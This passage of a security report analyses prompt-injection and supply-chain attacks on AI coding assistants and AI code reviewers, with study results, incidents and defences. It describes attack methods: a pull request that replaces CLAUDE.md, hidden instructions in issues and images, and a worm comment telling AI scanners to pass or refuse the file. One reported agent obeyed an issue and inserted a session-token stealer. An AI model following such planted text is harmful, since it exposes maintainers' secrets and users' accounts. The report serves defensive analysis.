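The study also tested five detectors of prompt injection on 100 clean instruction files and 100 copies with planted text.

| Detector | Planted files missed | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |

Instruction files are hard to check in this way because even clean ones consist of instructions to a model. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to classify them, missed the fewest planted files but flagged a third of the clean ones.

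The false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than they appear in the table, because half of the test files were malicious. If one shared file in 100 were malicious, then among 10,000 files PIShield would catch 79 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 1,089 clean ones. Only about one alarm in 15 would be real, and a maintainer would soon stop reading the alarms. These results apply only to detectors that judge a file's text, not to limits on what the assistant may install.

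### The same model in different harnesses

In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group, an academic security team, demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack that plants instructions inside an image. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that the assistant follows them during a later task. The result depended on the harness. DCOD's *Ghostcommit* (2026) reports that Cursor and Google's Antigravity, running Claude Sonnet, obeyed the instructions and wrote secrets into the project's code, while Claude Code, also running Claude Sonnet, recognised the instructions as malicious and refused.

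DCOD's conclusion that resistance depends on the harness and not on the model goes too far, because the model writes the refusal. Claude Code's harness may have presented the same material in a way that made the model more likely to refuse, but unlike a permission rule, that would not block the action every time. Users can't count on the model refusing again, especially since one result per harness gives no success rate.

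The larger studies do support the claim that the choice of harness affects vulnerability. In AIShellJack, Claude 4 Sonnet obeyed 69.1% of the payloads in Cursor but 52.2% in Copilot. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder-30B in six harnesses, and the average attack success rate ranged from 60% in OpenCode to 96% in Pi Coding Agent. They think the rates vary because harnesses use different system prompts and arrange the model's input differently, although nobody has yet isolated which differences are responsible. They also found almost no relationship between how well a harness performed its normal tasks and how vulnerable it was, so a vendor may be able to reduce the risk without making the assistant less useful.

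A success rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness. A project that runs the model in a different harness cannot assume that the model's safety results still apply.

### Comparing the designs

Besides using different harnesses, the studies differ in the age of their models, who approves the assistant's actions, how hard the attacker tries, and the type of project the assistant works on.

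#### Old and current models

AIShellJack tested models from the first half of 2025, so its rates describe products that have since changed substantially. Wang and colleagues tested much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and still found high rates. Those models had also been superseded by the end of 2026, and vendors have reported much lower rates for some of their successors in their own injection tests, such as Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5. The vendors used different attacks and tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the models alone. Measuring how much has improved would require running the same attack in the same harness on old and new models.

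#### Automatic and manual approval

Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both turned off approval prompts, which is realistic for a CI runner and for the many developers who do the same to save time. AIShellJack's rates are probably too high for a developer who reads every prompt, because some of the commands would look strange during a refactoring task. The package attack depends less on approval, because the developer would have to notice one unfamiliar package name in otherwise normal code. Neither study had a person answer the prompts, so how much protection manual approval gives is still unmeasured.

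#### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Attackers can revise a text that fails, and tests with fixed text don't allow for this. In *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected malicious skills published online and ran them in four assistants, which refused or ignored most of the hostile instructions. The researchers then built a system that rewrote a poisoned skill's instructions after each failure, and it was substantially more successful. The first result might be reassuring about the malicious skills already in circulation, but it would be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

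AIShellJack used fixed payloads that the researchers describe as fairly direct. This biases its success rates downward as an estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve, while automatic approval and the broad definition of success bias them upward. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

#### Laboratory and real repositories

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) used the most realistic projects, 20 working open-source repositories with real bug reports and test suites. The researchers planted malicious code instead of plain-language instructions, so their results bear only indirectly on prompt injection. An attack succeeded if a test server received a secret that the researchers had placed on the machine, a much stricter standard than AIShellJack's.

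In 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, the attack success rate depended heavily on the task: 45.5% when the user asked the assistant to run the tests, 24.9% for installing and building the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. In AIShellJack, changing the task made little difference. The findings are compatible because planted code does harm only if the task causes it to run, whereas the assistant reads an instruction file whatever the task. An AI reviewer that runs a contributor's tests is therefore doing the task on which these attacks succeeded most often.

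Zhu and colleagues also tried adding security rules to the assistant's instructions. Codex warned users more often, but the attack success rate did not fall significantly, often because the warning came after the code had run.

None of the three studies that reported success rates asked an assistant to judge a pull request. A study published in March 2026 found that a contributor's description of a change can mislead an AI reviewer about whether the change is safe. In October, Gong, Zhang and colleagues found that AI reviewers can approve a change that still contains an attacker's security flaw.

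### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table shows why a single estimate of how often coding assistants obey planted instructions, made by combining all these figures, would mean very little.

| | Planted material | Test cases counted | Success means | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed instructions in rules files | All 314 payloads | The assistant ran a command that matched the planted action, at least in part | 41.1% to 84.1%, by editor, model and codebase |
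| Wang and colleagues | Automatically refined instructions in instruction files | Tasks in which the assistant chose the right package without an attack | The assistant's code imported the substitute package | 15.9% to 100%, by harness, model and package |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fixed malicious code in project files | All runs | A test server received the secret | 8.6% to 45.5%, by task |

If an assistant started a planted command that then failed to send any data, Liu and colleagues would count the run as a success, while Zhu and colleagues would count it as a failure. Averaging the two studies' results would therefore combine measures of different events.

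An average would also depend on how many tests of each kind the researchers ran. Wang and colleagues found success rates of 79.3%, 53.3% and 18.6% on three collections of 981, 772 and 43 tasks respectively. The plain average is 50%, but weighting by the number of tasks raises it to 67%. Neither average describes a particular project. A maintainer whose assistant edits a large codebase would do better to start from the 18.6%, which comes from a small sample but measures changes to real projects.

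Even a well-chosen rate would cover only a single attempt by an attacker who has already got the text into a file the assistant loads. The chance of an actual compromise also depends on three things that laboratory experiments fix in advance: how often attackers try, how many projects load files from strangers, and what the assistant can reach when misled.

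## Observation of deployed systems

The best-documented attack on an AI reviewer in everyday use dates from February 2026, when a pull request replaced a project's CLAUDE.md and Claude refused to follow the new version. Attackers have done far more damage through ordinary workflow flaws and stolen credentials. In 2026, several also began using assistants' settings files to keep and spread access they already had.

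### A pull request that replaced CLAUDE.md

A GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked the automated workflows of public repositories in late February and early March 2026. Its profile described an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, describes each attack. This report needs some checking because its publisher, StepSecurity, sells a product that blocks such attacks.

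One target, ambient-code/platform, used Claude Code to review pull requests. On 28 February the bot opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of project documentation in CLAUDE.md with instructions to Claude, written in a friendly tone. The instructions were to add a note to the project's README, commit and push that change, and post a comment approving the pull request. The pull request's only other change was a trivial edit to a script.

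The review workflow ran on pull_request_target, so it had the project's credentials. It downloaded the head branch from the bot's fork, which put the replacement CLAUDE.md in Claude Code's working folder, and its prompt instructed Claude to read that file as the project's master instructions. Claude therefore received the stranger's text as official guidance, which is more useful to an attacker than placing the text in a pull-request description. The bot also tried to start a second workflow by posting a comment that asked Claude for a thorough review.

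Sharma compares the workflow with Anthropic's documentation and finds four departures from it.

| | Anthropic's documentation | The ambient-code workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Event that starts the review | pull_request in every example | pull_request_target |
| Permission over the code | Read | Write |
| Who may start a review | People with write access, by default | Any GitHub user |
| Code that the job downloads | No recommendation to use a fork's code | The contributor's head branch |

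These settings were not equally important. Either the ordinary event or the usual rule on who may start a review would have kept Claude from running for this contributor. If the folder had held the base branch, Claude would have loaded the genuine CLAUDE.md and seen the hostile text only in the diff. Read-only permission would have limited the damage but not prevented the attempt. Claude Code Action printed a warning that it was skipping the write-access check, but the job continued.

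#### The two refusals

The workflow used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a security notice at the start of its first review, Claude stated that the new CLAUDE.md contained a prompt injection attack and that it had not followed the injected instructions. It also warned that after a merge, every later Claude Code session in the project would load those instructions.

The bot then opened a second pull request, with the instructions rewritten to look like the project's review guidelines. This time the job's summary preserved the model's reasoning. Claude loaded the hostile CLAUDE.md along with five genuine guidance files, read the diff, and concluded that this pull request had introduced the version of CLAUDE.md in its context. It posted a review advising the maintainers not to merge. The review took 89 seconds and 14 tool calls, and cost $0.39.

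The diff may have made the attack easier to recognise. In the laboratory studies, the planted instruction file was part of the project, and the assistant could not tell who had written it. Here, the diff also showed the instructions as a stranger's change, next to the documentation that the change deleted. This could partly explain the contrast with the high success rates in those studies, although the models and the wording also differed.

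#### What the allowlist would have stopped

Sharma credits the tool allowlist as a second layer of protection. Claude could run only four GitHub commands, which let it view a pull request and its diff, list issues and post a comment. Even if misled, Claude could not have edited the README or pushed a commit. It could still have posted the false approval, because a reviewer needs permission to comment. GitHub does not count a comment as a formal approval, but a hurried maintainer might act on the comment anyway.

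The attacker had also relied on CLAUDE.md, whose instructions the model can reject. If the workflow used a version of Claude Code Action with the .mcp.json flaw described earlier, a settings file in the same pull request could have run a command on the runner even if Claude rejected those instructions.

### How the bot got into other projects

The campaign's other targets on StepSecurity's list had flaws that did not depend on an AI reviewer. Their workflows ran files from the contributor's fork, or pasted a name the contributor had chosen into a shell command.

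| Repository | Flaw in the workflow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| avelino/awesome-go | Ran a checking script from the fork | Stole a token with write access after six attempts in 18 hours |
| project-akri/akri | Let anyone start a job that ran a script from the fork | Ran code |
| microsoft/ai-discovery-agent | Pasted the branch name into a command | Probably ran code, judging by an unexplained delay of more than two minutes |
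| DataDog/datadog-iac-scanner | Pasted filenames into a command | Ran code and pushed a harmless commit |
| aquasecurity/trivy | Ran a set-up file from the fork | Stole a personal access token and took over the repository |
| RustPython/RustPython | Pasted the branch name into a command | Started a command that failed because of an encoding error |

The attacker did the most damage to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Nineteen minutes after the workflow ran, the attacker used the stolen token to push a commit directly. The attacker then made the repository private and renamed it, deleted years of releases, and published a suspicious file to the marketplace listing of Trivy's editor extension.

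StepSecurity's page gives the number of compromised targets as four, five or six out of seven in different places. Updates may explain part of the difference, but each figure also fits a different standard of proof. Code execution is confirmed in four repositories if one accepts Datadog's own report. Including Microsoft's repository, where the evidence is indirect, brings the count to five, and including RustPython, where the command started but failed, brings it to six.

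*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog's security staff, uses GitHub's log of the attacking account's activity. It counts 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments in nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. Sharma had reported at least 12 pull requests and at least seven repositories, and Sharma's list omitted Datadog's main repository, datadog-agent. Sharma says Datadog deployed fixes within nine hours, but in Datadog's timeline the fix was merged about eleven hours after the first pull request.

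Datadog confirms that the second attempt succeeded and that the attacker pushed a new branch to the repository, as StepSecurity had inferred from a delay in the logs. Datadog had little reason to exaggerate its own breach. Its organisation-wide rules kept the attacker away from the main branch and the release tags, and the workflow had no access to critical secrets.

Datadog also runs an AI reviewer that looks for malicious changes. It raised an alert 33 seconds after the first pull request opened, 16 seconds after the command had run and failed for reasons unrelated to the reviewer. The reviewer helped people respond quickly, but it could not have prevented an attack that took effect before its verdict.

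StepSecurity claims too much for its own product when it states that every attack in the campaign depended on a connection to the attacker's server, which its network filter would have blocked. As described on the same page, the attack on CLAUDE.md did not need that connection, because all three of its instructions could be carried out on GitHub.

### Other injection attempts in public repositories

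A few hours after the attack on its scanner, Datadog received two hostile issues in datadog-agent, aimed at a workflow that uses Claude Code Action to assign new issues to teams. One contained instructions to label every open issue, and the other contained instructions to change the file that assigns reviewers to parts of the code. Both included text meant to cancel defensive instructions in the workflow's prompt, so the attacker evidently knew some of those instructions. Claude identified both issues as manipulation and continued with its task.

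The two attempts on ambient-code bring the number of documented refusals in this campaign to four. This is encouraging but proves little about how often such attacks succeed. Even if they succeeded 53% of the time, four independent attempts would all fail in about one campaign in twenty. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of 21.7% for the probability that an attacker could mislead Claude Opus 4.6 at least once in 100 attempts.

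Microsoft saw injection attempts in public repositories that targeted AI workflows from several vendors. In one attempt, the attacker hid the instructions in an HTML comment inside an issue, where a browser does not display them.

In another case, the agent followed the attacker's instructions. It handled new issues in a fork of a large open-source documentation project, and could search the repository, read files and open pull requests. The attacker asked for a change, presented it as diagnostic telemetry, and listed the steps to take. The agent found the right page, added an invisible element that would steal visitors' session tokens, and opened a pull request with the change. For the attack to succeed, a person or an automatic rule still had to merge the pull request.

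Microsoft believes the attacker was testing texts on the fork before trying them elsewhere. If so, this success shows that the method worked on that agent but not that it harmed an outside project, and maintainers may see only the polished version of an attack. Microsoft doesn't say how many attempts it saw or how many repositories it watched, so its examples can't be used to estimate how often such attacks occur.

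Malware authors have also targeted AI reviewers. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a worm (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next) whose main file begins with a comment for any language model that might inspect it. Of the two known versions of the comment, one urges the model to declare the file clean, and the other contains material meant to trigger the model's safety training so that it refuses to analyse the file. No success rate exists for either, but the second would defeat any scanner that treats a refusal as a pass.

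### Tampered extensions

In July 2025 an attacker exploited Amazon's coding assistant, Q, by adding code to its Visual Studio Code extension, and did not have to hide instructions in anything the assistant read. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the compromise to an access token with excessive permissions in the extension's build configuration. The attacker used the token to commit the code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

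JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) reports that the added code started Amazon's command-line assistant with a prompt to wipe the machine and delete cloud resources. The model would have received the prompt as its user's request, so it had no suspicious outside text to reject. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the commit to 13 July and the release to 17 July. Amazon discovered the problem only on 23 July, after outside researchers raised it.

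AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that it had changed no customer's systems, so the incident did not show whether the assistant would have followed the instructions. According to CyberInsider, the attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater". Some press coverage, including *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025), mentioned a possible risk to a million developers, but that figure is a guess about how many a working version might have reached.

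A similar compromise succeeded in October 2026, when someone published a tampered version of the Claude Code extension on Open VSX, the marketplace that Cursor and several other editors use. It gave the attacker a way to log in to the developer's machine and sent back the names of stored credentials, but not their values. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that Cursor offered the extension for about 11 hours and estimated that at most 5,000 users were affected. The malware did not use the assistant. It relied only on the extension's popularity, so neither a better model nor a stricter tool allowlist would have helped.

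### Malware that persists in assistant settings

Malware authors began to edit assistants' settings because the program will run again, which is also why they edit a computer's start-up files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* describes an early case, a worm that the security company Socket found in at least 19 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The worm added a hostile MCP server to the settings of several assistants. Text from the server then told the assistant to collect keys and passwords.

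Later worms mostly used hooks, which work even if the model doesn't follow the attacker's instructions. The SANS Internet Storm Center traces this form of persistence to a May 2026 attack on the packages of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* lists a Claude Code settings file and a VS Code task file among the files the malware left behind.

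Some of this malware changes the settings in the user's home directory as well as those in a project. Tenable found that two related worms, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, search the home directory for assistants' settings files and add a session-start hook to them. Deleting the infected package or project does not remove the hook, which can also run in unrelated projects because these are the user's general settings.

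#### Miasma

The Miasma worm took the method furthest, in June 2026. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes how it used stolen GitHub credentials to commit files directly to its victims' repositories. In the case SafeDep examined most closely, the same commit reached five of one maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds. The commit was labelled as a dependency update but changed no dependencies. It added a program that steals credentials and set up Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and the project's test command to start it. The worm could then use each new victim's credentials to reach more repositories.

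The Claude Code and Gemini CLI settings files contained hooks and the VS Code file contained an automatic task, so these programs ran the command themselves. The Cursor file instead contained an instruction for the model to run it. Fogel makes the same distinction for a later variant, which searched for the files of fourteen assistants and related systems.

SafeDep writes that opening an infected folder runs the malware "with no further interaction". This is accurate for many of the most likely victims, who already work on the project and trusted its folder long ago. Mindgard and Immersive Labs wanted to protect these users with a new trust prompt. SafeDep's claim is too strong for a folder the user has never opened, because Claude Code and VS Code both ask first whether to trust it. Fogel adds that developers accept such prompts by reflex for a colleague's repository.

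Florescu (2026), who maintains the five repositories, investigated the theft with GitHub's help. *Miasma worm, Part 2* reports that GitHub's logs showed a token created in January, which the attacker used in June. Florescu had rebuilt both machines from scratch in May, but rebuilding a machine does not cancel tokens on GitHub's side. The worm had also put the same malware on a second branch of each repository, in commits that carried Florescu's name and dates up to two and a half years old. How the attacker first obtained the token is still only inferred.

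In the same campaign, somebody pushed a malicious commit to Microsoft's Azure/durabletask repository. Kurmi (2026) notes in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that the commit message described a code change, although the commit touched no source code. GitHub then disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. SafeDep names two Microsoft repositories that contained the hook, and the evidence doesn't support some accounts, including Fogel's, that the worm had reached all 73. Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content". According to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), Microsoft later said they were back after a review.

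#### From worms to targeted attacks

By the autumn, attackers who choose their victims were also using the method. On 16 November 2026, Google reported that a group it links to North Korea had attacked cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. Cornelißen explains in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) that the attackers posed as recruiters and persuaded people to run a script during a fake online meeting. After gaining access, they changed .claude/settings.json in the companies' internal repositories so that starting Claude Code downloaded a backdoor. They also named their GitHub tokens after Microsoft Copilot to avoid attention.

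This required only write access to the repositories, not a vulnerability in Claude Code. In both this case and Miasma, the attackers had the access of a compromised colleague. They had already got in through a stolen token or a deceived employee, and the settings file helped them stay and reach other people. Reports of malware in settings files are therefore good evidence that attackers find hooks useful, but they provide little evidence of how often an outsider's pull request succeeds.

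### What the counts measure

Hamsen and colleagues found more than 10,000 public workflows that use Claude Code Action. They do not explain how they searched, and the figure includes careful projects as well as careless ones. Novee's count is a closer measure of exposure: it found more than 100 repositories with configurations like those it attacked. However, nobody attacked these repositories to check whether some other restriction would have protected them, and the proportion affected cannot be calculated because the number of repositories examined is not given. Neither figure measures hidden text in instruction files.

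SafeDep's method for counting Miasma infections is clearer. Its researchers searched GitHub's code index for the worm's hook, found it in both the Claude Code and the Gemini CLI settings of 123 repositories, and published the list on 5 June. The search can't show what share of repositories were infected, because the index covers only default branches and leaves out large files, including the malware itself.

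In SafeDep's follow-up, *Miasma Worm*, the researchers checked every branch of the 123 listed repositories for the malware on 11 June, without opening or running any files.

| State on 11 June | Repositories | Share of the 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Still infected | 86 | 70% |
| Cleaned and still public | 21 | 17% |
| Disabled, deleted or private | 16 | 13% |

This measures how quickly known victims cleaned up, not how common infection was among all projects. Some maintainers had cleaned the main branch but missed copies elsewhere. Most of the repositories that recovered belonged to organisations with security staff, or to individual maintainers who had learned of the problem.

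Code searches can miss most infected repositories. A second search on the same day returned 58 repositories, only 17 of which were on the original list, so it found at most about a fifth of the 86 listed repositories that were still infected. The total number of infected repositories from both sources was also 123, by coincidence, with malware on 665 branches across 56 accounts.

SafeDep used GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, as a rough guide to how many developers might have a copy of an infected repository. Nobody knows how many of them opened that copy in an assistant while it was infected, so an infected repository does not mean that anyone lost credentials by opening it.

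Failed attacks are even harder to count. A refusal leaves evidence only if the job keeps its output and somebody reads it. The ambient-code workflow hid Claude's full output, but the job's public summary preserved the reasoning behind the second refusal. Anthropic has since turned that summary off by default, so outsiders will probably see fewer such records.

Successful attacks can also go unseen. hackerbot-claw drew attention to itself with its name and emoji, and the attacker who tampered with Amazon Q wanted publicity. But someone who persuades an AI reviewer to approve a subtle flaw has good reason to stay quiet, and the approval would look like any other. Known cases are therefore a poor sample of both successes and failures, and a success rate calculated from them would not be meaningful.

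## Defences that control which configuration and text are accepted

Nearly every attack described so far began when an assistant accepted a settings file, instruction file, plugin or passage of text from someone it should not have trusted. A harness can refuse some of this material by checking where it came from or whether it has changed since a person approved it. These checks give the same result every time and don't depend on the model. They don't help with material that a reviewer has to read, such as the diff. For that material, the defence relies on filters and the model's own resistance, which are both much less reliable.

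### Restoring the base branch's settings

The clearest example of a defence that checks where a file came from is Anthropic's fix for CVE-2026-47751, the flaw that let a contributor's .mcp.json run a command on the CI runner. According to Miggo's *CVE-2026-47751*, Claude Code Action now deletes a list of sensitive files from its copy of the head branch and restores the base branch's versions before starting Claude Code. Claude Code then finds the project's own settings and never loads the contributor's versions of those files, whatever they contain. Like a parameterised query, this defence doesn't depend on judging whether particular content is hostile.

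Restoring the repository's settings files keeps the deny rules and protective hooks that the project's maintainers have accepted. Tenable traces the flaw partly to the action loading these files by default. Anthropic could have made the action ignore them instead, but reviews would then run with fewer restrictions.

#### Which files the fix covers

NVD lists the .claude folder and .mcp.json, which together contain the project's hooks, permissions, environment variables and MCP servers, and any skills and commands stored in the folder. Miggo gives the same two as examples from a list, so the action may restore other files too.

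Neither description mentions CLAUDE.md, either at the top of the repository or in a subfolder. The files in subfolders are especially easy to overlook because they load later. A project should assume that a contributor's nested instruction files still reach the model unless the list in its version of the action shows otherwise. A fix limited to the two documented paths would also have left hackerbot-claw's replacement CLAUDE.md in place.

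A project could guard against changes to instruction files at every directory depth by starting the harness in a copy of the base branch and supplying the diff as text. This would make it harder for the reviewer to open the changed files in full or run their tests.

The action takes the name of the base branch from the pull request, and GitHub lets the contributor choose which of the project's branches to target. A contributor could therefore target an abandoned release branch with a permissive tool allowlist, and the review would use that branch's settings. GitHub closed a similar gap for workflows by always taking them from the default branch. Projects that use the action would do well to correct the settings on old branches or delete those branches.

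#### When the change is legitimate

When a maintainer opens a pull request that adds an MCP server or tightens a permission, the AI reviewer can read the change in the diff but works under the old settings, so it can't try the new ones. The new settings first take effect after the merge, perhaps in a job with secrets, and a broken hook may go unnoticed until the next review. Restoring the old files also means that the folder no longer matches the head branch exactly. A test that reads one of these files may give a different result, and a job that commits its work must leave them out or it will undo the maintainer's change. These drawbacks seem small because most projects rarely edit these files.

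#### Evidence and reach

Tenable checked the fix on 25 March 2026, the day after Anthropic confirmed its release, and found that it seemed to work. Adversa AI later demonstrated the same attack route, which leaves some doubt about whether the fix works in particular versions or set-ups.

Projects that referred to the action by a moving label such as "v1" got the fix automatically, while those that had pinned an older version had to update, according to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. The underlying GitHub advisory appeared on 10 June, eleven weeks after Anthropic confirmed the fix and five weeks before the NVD entry.

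Restoring files from the base branch does not block hostile text in the title, description, comments or diff. It also leaves the contributor's build scripts and tests in place, so a reviewer that runs them still runs untrusted code. A compromised colleague who can change the base branch controls the files that the action restores.

### Asking again after a change

Developers may be editing settings on their own machines, so a harness there can't simply restore the base branch's version. It can detect changes and ask for approval again. Anthropic holds that trusting a folder covers later branches, which Immersive Labs and Mindgard dispute. OpenAI closed a similar report from Mindgard but has since added a renewed check for hooks.

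Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes how Codex's controls on hooks developed. Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from projects that the user had not trusted. Version 0.129.0 began to store a hash of each hook's definition, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up. Users now decide whether to trust a project's hooks separately from whether to trust the project itself.

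Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*. This is safer than a prompt with "yes" already selected, because a user who does nothing is protected. It suits a CI runner less well, because nobody is there to review the hook. OpenAI provides an option to run hooks without this review, intended for automation that has already checked them by other means. A project that used this option on a stranger's head branch would lose the protection. Organisations can use a stricter setting that allows only the administrator's hooks and ignores those from projects, users and plugins.

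Harnesses differ in which configuration changes they detect. Gemini CLI keeps a fingerprint of each project hook and warns the user if the hook's name or command changes, for example after new commits are pulled. Since July 2025, Cursor has asked users to approve changed MCP servers again, as Check Point Research confirmed.

| Harness | What prompts a new review | What can change without one |
|---|---|---|
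| Codex | A new or changed hook definition | Scripts that a hook runs, and the project's MCP servers |
| Gemini CLI | A changed hook name or command | Scripts that the command runs |
| Cursor | Any change to an MCP server's entry | Scripts or packages that the entry refers to |
| Claude Code | No separate review of hooks in a trusted folder | Hooks and environment variables in the project's settings |

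#### What a stored hash misses

Hashing a hook's definition does not detect changes to the script that the hook runs, as Mindgard warned. Datadog Security Labs found two ways to run code without declaring a hook, one in Codex and one in Claude Code. Codex started a project's MCP server as soon as the user opened the trusted project. Claude Code let a project's settings change where the computer looked for programs, so its start-up calls to Git could run a program from the repository. Neither method needed a response from the model or approval for a shell command.

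Datadog sells a product that detects such attacks, but these are straightforward demonstrations of what the two harnesses did. They also show why a list of forbidden environment variables would always be incomplete. Any program can treat a variable as an instruction to run something. A short list of variables that a project may set would be easier to defend, although it would be too restrictive for some projects.

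Immersive Labs, which proposed hashing the settings files, describes another change that a hash can't detect. An MCP server's entry may name a package that the harness downloads from a public registry. An attacker can publish a new version of that package without changing the entry or its hash. Hashing every file in the repository wouldn't solve this, and would trigger a new prompt after almost every edit.

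Renewed approval helps when a developer switches to a stranger's branch and sees that a command has changed. It relies on the developer reading the approval request, and it doesn't protect against hostile text in files that the harness doesn't treat as settings. For example, a harness that requires approval for hooks but not for instruction files would have loaded hackerbot-claw's CLAUDE.md without requesting approval.

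### Owner review and hidden characters

Both restoration and stored hashes assume that the accepted version is good. To protect that version, a project can require a particular person to approve every change to it. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS lists paths and the people responsible for them. A branch rule can block a merge that changes one of those paths until an owner approves. GitHub reads the list from the base branch, so a contributor can't avoid this approval by removing an entry in the same pull request.

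The list should include settings files and instruction files at every depth, and anything the instruction files import. It should also include CODEOWNERS itself, or a later pull request could remove the other entries unnoticed. Shared rules files that a developer copies in from elsewhere need the same treatment, because Wang and colleagues assume this route for their package attack.

Owner review partly addresses Mindgard's objection that reviewers overlook small changes to settings files, because the request goes to someone who knows why the file matters. Hostile wording may still get past an owner. Wang and colleagues required their planted text to stay meaningful, and when Claude Code complied, it usually treated the text as project policy. A human owner might also read a line favouring one package over another as project policy. None of the experiments on planted instructions measured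 how often owners notice them.

The approval also comes too late for an assistant that starts on the head branch before the merge. The rule may stop a compromised colleague if someone else owns the files, since GitHub doesn't count an author's approval of their own pull request. But a project with a single maintainer has nobody else to ask, and administrators can often bypass the rule. Projects should also apply the rule to direct pushes, or malware such as Miasma can commit its settings files without opening a pull request.

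An owner also needs to see everything in the file, and GitHub helps by warning about hidden characters. Some of these characters have legitimate uses, such as in Persian and certain emoji, so a warning is more sensible than a ban.

The check misses text in ordinary characters that doesn't appear on the page. Several of the attackers described earlier hid instructions this way, in HTML comments and hidden attributes. A harness can strip these from issues and pull-request descriptions before it builds the model's input, usually with little downside. It can't safely strip them from source code, because the reviewer has to examine the file as it will run. Neither defence stops visible instructions or text inside an image, which Ghostcommit used.

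### Pinned plugins

Plugins often reach a developer's machine without passing through a pull request, so the project's review rules don't cover them. Red Hat (2026) explains that a Claude Code plugin's components run with all the user's permissions, and that a user who reinstalls the plugin gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment. A malicious commit to that branch reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. Users agree to a single installation, but it may bring in a skill that runs a command, which starts a script, which contacts an MCP server.

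The usual defence is to pin the plugin to a reviewed version. Git identifies each snapshot of a repository by a commit hash, a 40-character value that is in practice unique. A marketplace reviews one snapshot and records its hash, and the assistant should install only that snapshot. Red Hat writes that Claude Code's plugin updates have no version pinning, which appears to conflict with accounts of marketplaces that pin every plugin. Both claims can be right if a marketplace is allowed to omit the hash from a listing.

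#### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of Air Security showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned snapshot of a plugin but never checked which snapshot they had received (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Git allows a branch name to look like a commit hash, and uses the branch if a name could mean either. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the assistant would report a clean installation of the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result, in which it fetched the right snapshot but a later step could replace it before the files reached the disk.

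The researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does nothing to trigger it. The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, but a pin is meant to protect users in that case. Without verification, the pin protected users from an author's careless update but not from a hostile author or a stolen account.

The fix is one line of code that makes the harness check, after the download, which snapshot is in the folder and stop unless it matches the pin. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September 2026, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product, so remaining Gemini CLI users can't rely on the pin.

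Cursor's old approval rule had a similar weakness because it recorded only a server's name. In both cases, the harness needed to check the content rather than the label.

#### What a verified pin leaves open

A correct pin preserves whatever the reviewer approved, including anything the reviewer missed. It covers the plugin's own files but not packages or scripts that those files download later, and a remote MCP server can change its tool definitions without any change to the plugin. Codex also skips a plugin's hooks until the user has reviewed their definitions, but this doesn't help if an attacker changes only the script behind an approved hook.

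*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* recommends that publishers sign tool definitions cryptographically and give every version a fixed identity. A harness could then detect an impostor or a tool that changed after approval. But the survey notes that a signature proves who published a tool, not the publisher's intentions. A misled model can also misuse a genuine tool, such as one that deletes files.

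Pinning also delays fixes, as it did for projects that had pinned a vulnerable version of Claude Code Action, so someone has to review new versions and update the pin.

### Training models to rank instructions

None of these checks can keep out the text of a pull request, because the reviewer has to read it. Model developers therefore train their models to weigh instructions by their source. In a scheme that the survey attributes to Wallace and colleagues, the system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's instructions, then tool results and other outside content. The training includes examples in which these sources conflict, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked one. An AI reviewer trained this way should review instructions in a pull-request description without obeying them.

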